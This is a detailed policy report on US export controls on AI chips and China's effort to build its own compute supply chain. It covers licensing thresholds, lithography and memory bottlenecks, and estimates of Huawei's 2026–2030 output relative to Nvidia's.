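# AI chip export controls when the rival builds its own compute stack

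## What the controls restrict and what a domestic compute stack is

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend 950, and the processing capacity it supplies is called compute. The restrictions also cover the machines, memory and factories used to make the chips. China buys the foreign chips it can still get and makes its own to replace the rest, so the effect of the controls depends on both supplies.

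### The parts of an AI chip

AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It has one processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the die and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The later H200 has the same processor die with six stacks of newer memory, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank. Packaging, the last step of manufacture, joins the die and the stacks into one unit.

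Companies in several countries contribute to making an Nvidia AI chip. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the die on a 4-nanometre process node. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means denser transistors. South Korean and American companies supply most of the memory. The chipmaking machines come largely from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Larger dies tend to have lower yields, which is one reason Nvidia now joins two dies in its newest chips.

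Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over an enormous quantity of data. Processor speed is usually the limit in training. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

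A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce each word fragment for a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which it can do about 48 times a second at 3.35 terabytes per second. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 fragments in the same second. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users with each read, but a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can still be good at running models while being poor at training them.

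### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula as

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × b

where MAC TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations.

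Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, and the rules exclude the resulting speedup. Without it, the speed is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second, so the product is the same. When a chip's products differ, its TPP is the highest one.

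A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Since October 2023, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 has also needed one if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the density test is meant to catch efficient new chips in the lower TPP range without restricting old data-centre chips and gaming hardware. A lighter tier of control begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia built the H20 for China to stay below that threshold. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

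Analysts often count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak arithmetic speed. An H20 is about 0.15 H100-equivalents. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory, so it understates the value of the H20, which IFP calls highly competitive on price for some inference work.

### The five kinds of control

The rules now cover finished chips, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory, manufacturing by foreign foundries, and remote access.

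Exporters of finished chips must apply for a licence, and for most of the period BIS has reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial". The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. The rule also covers chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment (the foreign direct product rule). Sellers need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in another country. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

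Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit China's ability to make substitute chips. They cover the most advanced lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and various tools for etching and depositing material. Because Washington cannot do this alone, it has negotiated parallel restrictions with the Netherlands and Japan, but members of Congress still complain about gaps between the three regimes. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill meant to tighten the restrictions and align the allies' controls with them. Machines are easier to police than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and need expert installation and maintenance, whereas chips are made by the million and fit in a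 suitcase.

The memory control targets HBM sold separately, which a Chinese firm could package with its own processor. Exporting this memory requires a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the old HBM2 standard generally falls within this limit, while HBM2e and later standards generally exceed it. The limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so when BIS allows an AI chip into China, the chip's memory is allowed in too.

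Foundry rules cover a different route, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and has a factory abroad make it. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to produce 2 million dies for its Ascend 910 processors, according to CSIS. BIS had told foundries in 2023 to investigate any order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025 it shifted the burden of proof to foundries, which must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised company designed it or the foundry can overcome the presumption in one of a few specified ways.

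Remote access means renting computing time on chips in another country. The early rules mostly did not restrict it. CSET observed in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones, and expected BIS to revisit the issue. BIS did so three years later, in the rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply more than a set amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered customers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep buyers from circumventing the limits on physical shipments.

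### Chronology

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the policy to 2018, when the United States began tightening restrictions mostly by naming individual Chinese firms. Controls on whole classes of AI chips came later.

- **7 October 2022:** BIS required licences for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips, and for advanced chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its restricted chips with slower links.
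- **17 October 2023:** BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which caught both of those chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is the official text.
- **December 2024:** BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more entities on its list of restricted parties.
- **January 2025:** The foundry rule appeared. So did BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries.
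- **April to August 2025:** The second Trump administration required a licence for the H20, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and then approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, a month after President Trump announced that he would allow their sale.
- **19 November 2026:** An interim final rule on remote access took effect. It also narrowed the foundry routes and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

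Since 2025 the government has loosened limits on some finished chips while tightening limits on other ways to get compute.

### The layers of a domestic compute stack

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on the American market with the best one exportable to China. Under the 2025 thresholds, the American chip had 23.6 times the TPP, and approval of the H200 cut that to 3.54 times. Both ratios use the newest chip's speed on 4-bit numbers, a format that frontier developers had not yet fully exploited for training as of December 2025, according to IFP. At 8 bits, the ratios are closer to 15 and 2.3. The larger problem with the comparison is its stated assumption that no company beyond the reach of US controls makes a comparable chip.

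A domestic compute stack, meaning everything a country needs to produce AI compute without foreign permission, would make that assumption false. Chinese firms are working on every layer of it.

| Layer | What it contributes | Suppliers outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Print, etch and deposit circuits on silicon | US, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | AMEC |
| Factories | Turn designs into working dies | TSMC | SMIC |
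| Memory | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Chip designs | Fix what the processor can do | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei, Biren |
| Networking | Joins thousands of chips into one system | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Software | Lets developers program the chips | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei |
| Data centres | House, power and rent out the chips | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent |

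A layer of the stack can carry a Chinese company's name and still depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC made some Ascend dies in Taiwan from a Chinese design, and that supply stopped when TSMC discovered the fraud. CXMT, which leads China's work on HBM, could still buy American chipmaking tools as of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. A factory that runs on imported machines may keep producing for years after a ban, but it will have trouble expanding or replacing worn parts. The layers also vary in quality. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, so a chip can do less work in practice than its rated speed suggests.

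CSIS argues that export controls are relevant only while the United States and its allies possess chip technologies that "China wants and needs". This seems right over the very long run, but need is a matter of degree. Foreign technology is still very valuable to a country whose complete domestic stack produces too few chips, or chips that are slow and expensive.

### Three aims and one definition

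People who argue about whether the controls work often have different goals in mind. The goal may be to stop China from obtaining some capability at all, such as training frontier models for advanced weapons, to slow China down, or to keep the United States ahead. The Congressional Research Service finds versions of all three in official statements, and a policy can serve one while undermining another. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales possible, refers to maintaining American "technological superiority" and attaches conditions meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Selling H200s under those conditions may be compatible with keeping the United States ahead. It is much harder to reconcile with slowing China down, unless the sales hold back China's own chip industry enough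 to offset the compute they add.

In this report, the effectiveness of the controls means the difference between the rival's AI progress with them and its progress without them. Suppose, with invented dates, that American developers reach some capability in March 2026 and Chinese developers reach it in June 2027. The capability lag, the time by which the rival's best models trail the leader's, is 15 months. If the Chinese developers would have reached it in December 2026 without the controls, the controls account for 6 of those months and other causes account for the remaining 9.

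Neither a strong new Chinese model nor a long lag shows whether the controls have worked, because every estimate of their effectiveness depends on assumptions about what would have happened without them. The domestic stack is the hardest part to estimate. In 2014, well before the chip controls, China adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so part of the stack would exist anyway. But CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated the effort, and only that acceleration counts against them. If it is large enough, the controls could slow China for some years and speed it up afterwards, so any claim about effectiveness needs a date. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) records a bill, advanced by a House committee in April, that would order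 a State Department report on the controls' effectiveness.

The path from a denied chip to slower AI has several links:

chips made at home + foreign chips obtained → usable compute → AI progress → deployment

Controls on chipmaking machines, memory and foundries target the compute China produces domestically. Controls on finished chips and remote access target foreign compute, including chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent. The two sources may not be independent, because foreign sales can take customers and revenue from Chinese chipmakers. Displacement is the domestic compute that is never built for this reason. The larger it is, the less a foreign sale adds to China's total compute.

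Adding up the chips gives only rated capacity. Usable compute also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that real work achieves, and networking and software affect this as much as the processor does. AI progress depends on usable compute and on algorithms, data and talent, which chip controls don't directly block. Deployment also needs compute, since every answer a model gives takes processing time, but others can supply some of it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so a Chinese model can spread abroad on chips that China doesn't own.

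## How many AI chips China can make at home

China's output of AI chips depends on how many working dies its foundries produce, how much fast memory is available to pair with them, and how much arithmetic each finished chip can do. US and allied controls affect all three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of compute, attributes about 80% of China's AI compute production to Huawei. Most estimates of national output therefore start with Huawei and SMIC, the foundry it relies on.

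### Why SMIC is stuck at 5 to 7 nanometres

Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls bar it from selling them to China, so SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. Its best machines are immersion scanners, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

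One exposure on an immersion scanner can print features of the 28-nanometre class. SMIC gets down to 7 nanometres by multiple patterning, which means splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another on the same layer. ASML's current flagship immersion scanners expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If a layer needs four exposures, the same machine finishes about 80 wafers an hour. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and every extra step adds to the risk of ruining the wafer.

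SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia has chosen for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should add about 20%, but TSMC is due to reach 1.6- and 1.4-nanometre-class processes by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density advantage to stay at about two to one through 2030. SMIC could increase density somewhat with more DUV patterning steps, but each machine would then finish fewer wafers.

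### China's own lithography machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML scanners it has already installed, and Chinese factories still import large numbers of less advanced DUV models. They may soon have a domestic alternative. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026) reports that state-owned Aishengna has begun mass-producing an immersion scanner and plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion systems in a typical year.

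This was earlier than some forecasters expected. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that only a month before, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would reach commercial-scale production of such machines in the mid-2030s. Five machines awaiting tests are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but 20 machines in regular use by the end of 2027 would make the predicted date look much too late.

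The machine's quality is unproven. The Financial Times compared the prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025 with an ASML model from 2008, and nobody has published throughput or alignment figures for the production version. JP Morgan's analysts, quoted by Potkin, stress that mass production depends on yield and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

The machine also depends on foreign parts, including many critical components from Japan. Tom's Hardware attributes the low 2026 target to supplier delays. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. For the next few years, these scanners will probably be useful mainly as a backup in case Western governments stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, as a bill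 in Congress proposes.

Chinese EUV machines are much further off. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation of a prototype in Shenzhen, which former ASML engineers completed in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had produced no working chips. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main difficulty was getting optics as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

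The light source is a problem too, because a dim one exposes wafers slowly. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a source of just over 15 watts, built with 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs three to five years to commercialise the technology. Even if China made a first working chip with EUV in 2028 or 2030, it would still have to build a reliable machine and produce it in numbers, so EUV is unlikely to add much to Chinese chip output before the early 2030s.

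### Yield and die size

Every wafer has defects, and a large die is more likely than a small one to contain at least one. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI works through an example with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have two defects on average, and only about 12% of them would have none. The table extends the calculation to Huawei's AI chips, using a standard 300-millimetre wafer and ignoring the partial dies at its edge.

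| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 516 | 70% | 361 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 177 | 35% | 62 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 106 | 18% | 19 |
| 800 mm² | 88 | 12% | 11 |

The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Chipmakers can use some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part, so the real penalty for larger dies is probably smaller than the table shows.

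Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. On these assumptions, a wafer supplies enough dies for 9 of the older chips or 31 of the newer ones. The 950 is slower, at about half the speed of an H100, compared with about 0.8 times for the 910C based on Epoch AI's figures. But a wafer of 950 dies still provides about 16 H100-equivalents, compared with 7 for a wafer of 910C dies.

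This probably explains why Huawei's own roadmap had its 2026 chips performing worse than its best chip of 2025. McGuire pointed out the drop in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, and suspected that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies. Large dies are affordable at TSMC's yields, but once Huawei had to depend on SMIC, smaller and weaker chips were the better use of a wafer.

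Some capacity is also lost after the die leaves the factory. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire multiplied three rates that he called generous: 30% of dies work, 75% of those survive packaging, and half of SMIC's advanced wafers go to AI chips, not phones or other products. Together they leave about 11% of the AI chips that the wafers could hold. At that rate, he estimated, Huawei would need 11 million wafers to match Nvidia's output in 2027. TSMC processes about 17 million a year for all its customers. McGuire assumed that Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Epoch AI's ratio for that year is about 17.5, which would reduce the requirement to a little over 7 million wafers, still far more than SMIC could supply.

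### Memory, the present bottleneck

In 2026 Huawei has had more trouble getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than processor dies. HBM consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips (DRAM), and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. When the United States was about to restrict HBM sales to China in late 2024, Chinese firms bought as much as they could. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

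Epoch AI then estimates how much of the stockpile is left, assuming that 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes in late 2024 and 2025, including the memory lost in the fifth of packages that fail. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, at 128 gigabytes each and with the same failure rate. Huawei also put smuggled memory into 910Cs in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026 and raises that year's estimate to 430,000 chips before the stockpile runs out.

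China's own supply of HBM comes mainly from CXMT. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM in late 2025, and expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 by 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each of these rates only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so less of this HBM reaches Huawei in any given year than the monthly rates would imply. These two adjustments alone cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

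Reports on CXMT's progress differ. The Investor, a Korean business site, relays a report that CXMT is making small quantities of HBM3E, the memory used in the H200, and that Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon are testing it. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, which draws on ZDNet Korea, says that even the older HBM3 was still in testing and would probably not reach mass production in 2026. Both may be right, because a company can make samples of an advanced product long before it can make the product cheaply. CXMT, like SMIC, has no EUV machines and has to rely on multiple patterning, so Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* names yield as the main concern.

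Huawei has adapted by designing the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same dies, one of which apparently doesn't need HBM. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of fast memory at 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheap memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume.

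The slower version, the 950PR, suits prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's whole input, such as a long document, at once. Each read from memory supports a lot of arithmetic in this stage, so slow memory has little effect on performance. The next stage, decode, needs high memory bandwidth because the model writes its answer one fragment at a time. Huawei can save its scarce HBM for decode by running prefill on the 950PR.

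### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support, and then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. The last column below divides Epoch's total among the four sources.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
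| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The same method gives an estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each rated at about a seventh of the computing power, so the total computing power of its output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%.

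The total is more reliable than the breakdown, and it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI derives the smuggling figure from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative, but smuggled memory supports only about a twentieth of the compute in the table. If CXMT made no usable HBM in 2026, the total would fall by about 14%, to 760,000 H100-equivalents.

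More than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 compute depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that is about to run out. Epoch AI therefore also models what Huawei could produce with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei would then produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028, when Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

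That projection leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. If it is, chips with all-Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI excludes such chips from the later years because Huawei's roadmap didn't include any more of them. However, AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei announced two versions of the next chip as well, a 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third. If the 960PR also uses slower memory, the 1% figure is too low.

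The same announcement brought the 960DT forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The earlier launch gives Huawei a better chip but doesn't by itself increase memory production.

### From scarce memory to weak chips

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, the usable memory that each company has and the compute that it attaches to each gigabyte:

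2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, because CXMT expands and its yields improve. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Memory explains most of the compute gap now, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips explains nearly half of it, and more memory would help Huawei less than it would today.

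The second factor is less certain because it depends on a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, which it expects to make up most of Nvidia's production in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports said it would have a terabyte, but Nvidia has since looked at versions with less because memory is scarce worldwide. If each chip had a terabyte, Nvidia would have far less compute per gigabyte, and the 2028 gap would be much closer to 20 than to 100.

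Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is arguably the fairer measure for decode, because it limits decode speed. The 2028 share is three times Huawei's share by arithmetic, but Nvidia is still about 32 times ahead.

Huawei plans to double chip performance with each generation, so that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's process can provide only about 20% more density, so nearly all of the remaining gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies lower yields, and a bigger package has more parts that can fail and costs more to discard. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its dies are denser. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip, now about 7 to 1, to reach 17.5 to 1 in 2027, and judges that Huawei will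 remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Larger clusters and better software could make up some of the difference in practice.

Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory industry starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some published estimates, and devotes 30% of them to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The specifications of Huawei's 2030 chip are guesses, and Epoch AI presents the calculation as one scenario rather than a forecast.

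In this scenario, the controls could still keep the United States ahead, but they probably could not deny China the compute for a fixed capability, such as training a model as strong as today's best. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, probably further than the percentages suggest, since they compare Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output. But Huawei would be making 14 to 20 times as much compute as in 2026, and at least half as much as Nvidia makes this year.

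### What LogicFolding could change after 2030

Huawei can still stack transistors if SMIC can't make them much smaller. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor across two or more layers of silicon and joins them face to face. The layers are joined by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads on the two surfaces directly and allows far more links in the same area than the solder bumps inside an HBM stack. Signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die, so the chip can run faster or use less power. Huawei also hopes to bond memory directly onto logic. At present, data enters a die through its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. Connections across the whole face would let bandwidth grow as fast as computing capacity.

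Huawei is trying the method on phone chips before using it for AI chips. It reports that the partly folded 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, and either 41% lower power or a 13% higher peak clock speed. Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, which it considers equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process.

The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, and it will be much harder to make than a phone chip. An AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Both dies in a two-layer stack must also work. If Huawei bonded untested Kirin dies with a 70% yield, about half of the stacks (49%) would work. For dies of 800 square millimetres, the share would be under 2%. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones avoids most of that loss, but the bad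 dies are still wasted.

Export controls do little to block the first steps in chip stacking. Epoch AI finds that they don't cover most of the equipment for two-layer bonding, including the bonders and the tools that align and polish the wafers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonder, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The controls do cover some of the tools for etching and filling the vertical connections that stacks of three or more layers need. Huawei will probably need such stacks to meet its 2031 target.

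LogicFolding would improve individual chips more than it would relieve the shortage of wafers. A folded chip with twice the transistors uses twice the silicon, so SMIC would get the same number of transistors from each wafer. Total computing output would rise only through higher speeds, lower power consumption and better use of memory. Nvidia will reportedly also stack dies in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process to reach a density of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre. If Huawei's plan works, the gap between individual Huawei and Nvidia chips would not grow much further after 2030, but closing it would take something more, such as EUV.

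### How an earlier forecast has held up

McGuire's December 2025 analysis offers a check on this kind of modelling. He used a median case, based on the high end of public estimates, and an aggressive case with twice as many chips.

| | 2025 chips | 2026 chips | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
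| Epoch AI's estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Just under 4% |

He underestimated the number of chips. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei shipments in China in 2025. That is double his median case and four times the US Commerce Department's prediction of 200,000. SemiAnalysis had expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000 or 300,000. Huawei made more chips from its stockpiled foreign dies and memory than these forecasters assumed it could.

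McGuire's broader conclusion has held up better. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of Huawei's chip production is 50% above his median case, but Huawei's total compute is still only about 4% of Nvidia's. A few hundred thousand more Ascends make little difference when each has half the computing power of an H100 and Nvidia's total is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is higher than McGuire forecast partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, fewer than his 6.75 million.

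Both analyses rely on the roadmaps that Huawei and Nvidia publish, so they aren't fully independent, and the 2026 figures are still estimates. The errors for 2025 are a reason to trust the share more than the chip count, and to be cautious about McGuire's prediction that Huawei's share will fall to between 1% and 2% in 2027.

### Other chipmakers and more favourable estimates

Huawei made about half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips that IDC counted in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX together accounted for another 12%. Alibaba may be growing quickly. People close to the company put total shipments of its Zhenwu chip at "several hundred thousand", according to China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (February 2026).

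These companies account for a smaller share of China's AI compute than of its AI chips. CSIS notes that Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is supposedly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which is about 0.15 H100-equivalents. If all the chips Alibaba's T-Head unit shipped in 2025 were that fast, they amounted to about 40,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei makes 80% of the national total, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The other makers also compete with Huawei for the same memory, which is why Epoch AI lowers its estimate of Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

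Other published estimates look much better for China, mainly because they measure something else.

| Estimate | What it measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | AI chips shipped in China | 41% |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | China's AI chip market | 50% |
| DIGITIMES, forecast for 2026 | World market for high-end AI chips | About 13% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's | Under 4% |

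Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise simply because Nvidia sells less there. Nvidia still shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Chip counts also ignore differences in performance. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with Huawei shipping more than half. If Huawei ships only slightly more than half, its total will be well below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. So an unusually low chip count doesn't explain the low share Epoch AI gives Huawei.

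The best argument for a more hopeful view of Chinese chip production is the growth of China's toolmakers. CSIS reports that they had only 10 to 15% of the domestic market before the controls tightened, and that their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. They now supply about 40% of etching and thin-film deposition equipment. CSIS warns that most of these sales are probably for making older types of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment domestically. This requirement will give Chinese toolmakers customers even while their products are inferior.

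### How much of the shortfall the controls cause

Huawei's AI chips are limited by manufacturing and memory supply rather than by the skill of its designers. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei had, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, made by TSMC. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by his account Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, when it returned with a substantially worse one. The 950PR's older SMIC process, small dies and slow memory all result from losing access to foreign factories, machines or HBM.

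The controls account for only part of the gap. Without them, Huawei would still have to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's capacity and for Korean memory, and even Nvidia can't get as much memory as it wants. CXMT would still be years behind Samsung. But if Huawei could order from TSMC, it would immediately get twice the transistor density and much better yields, which no amount of Chinese investment is likely to provide this decade.

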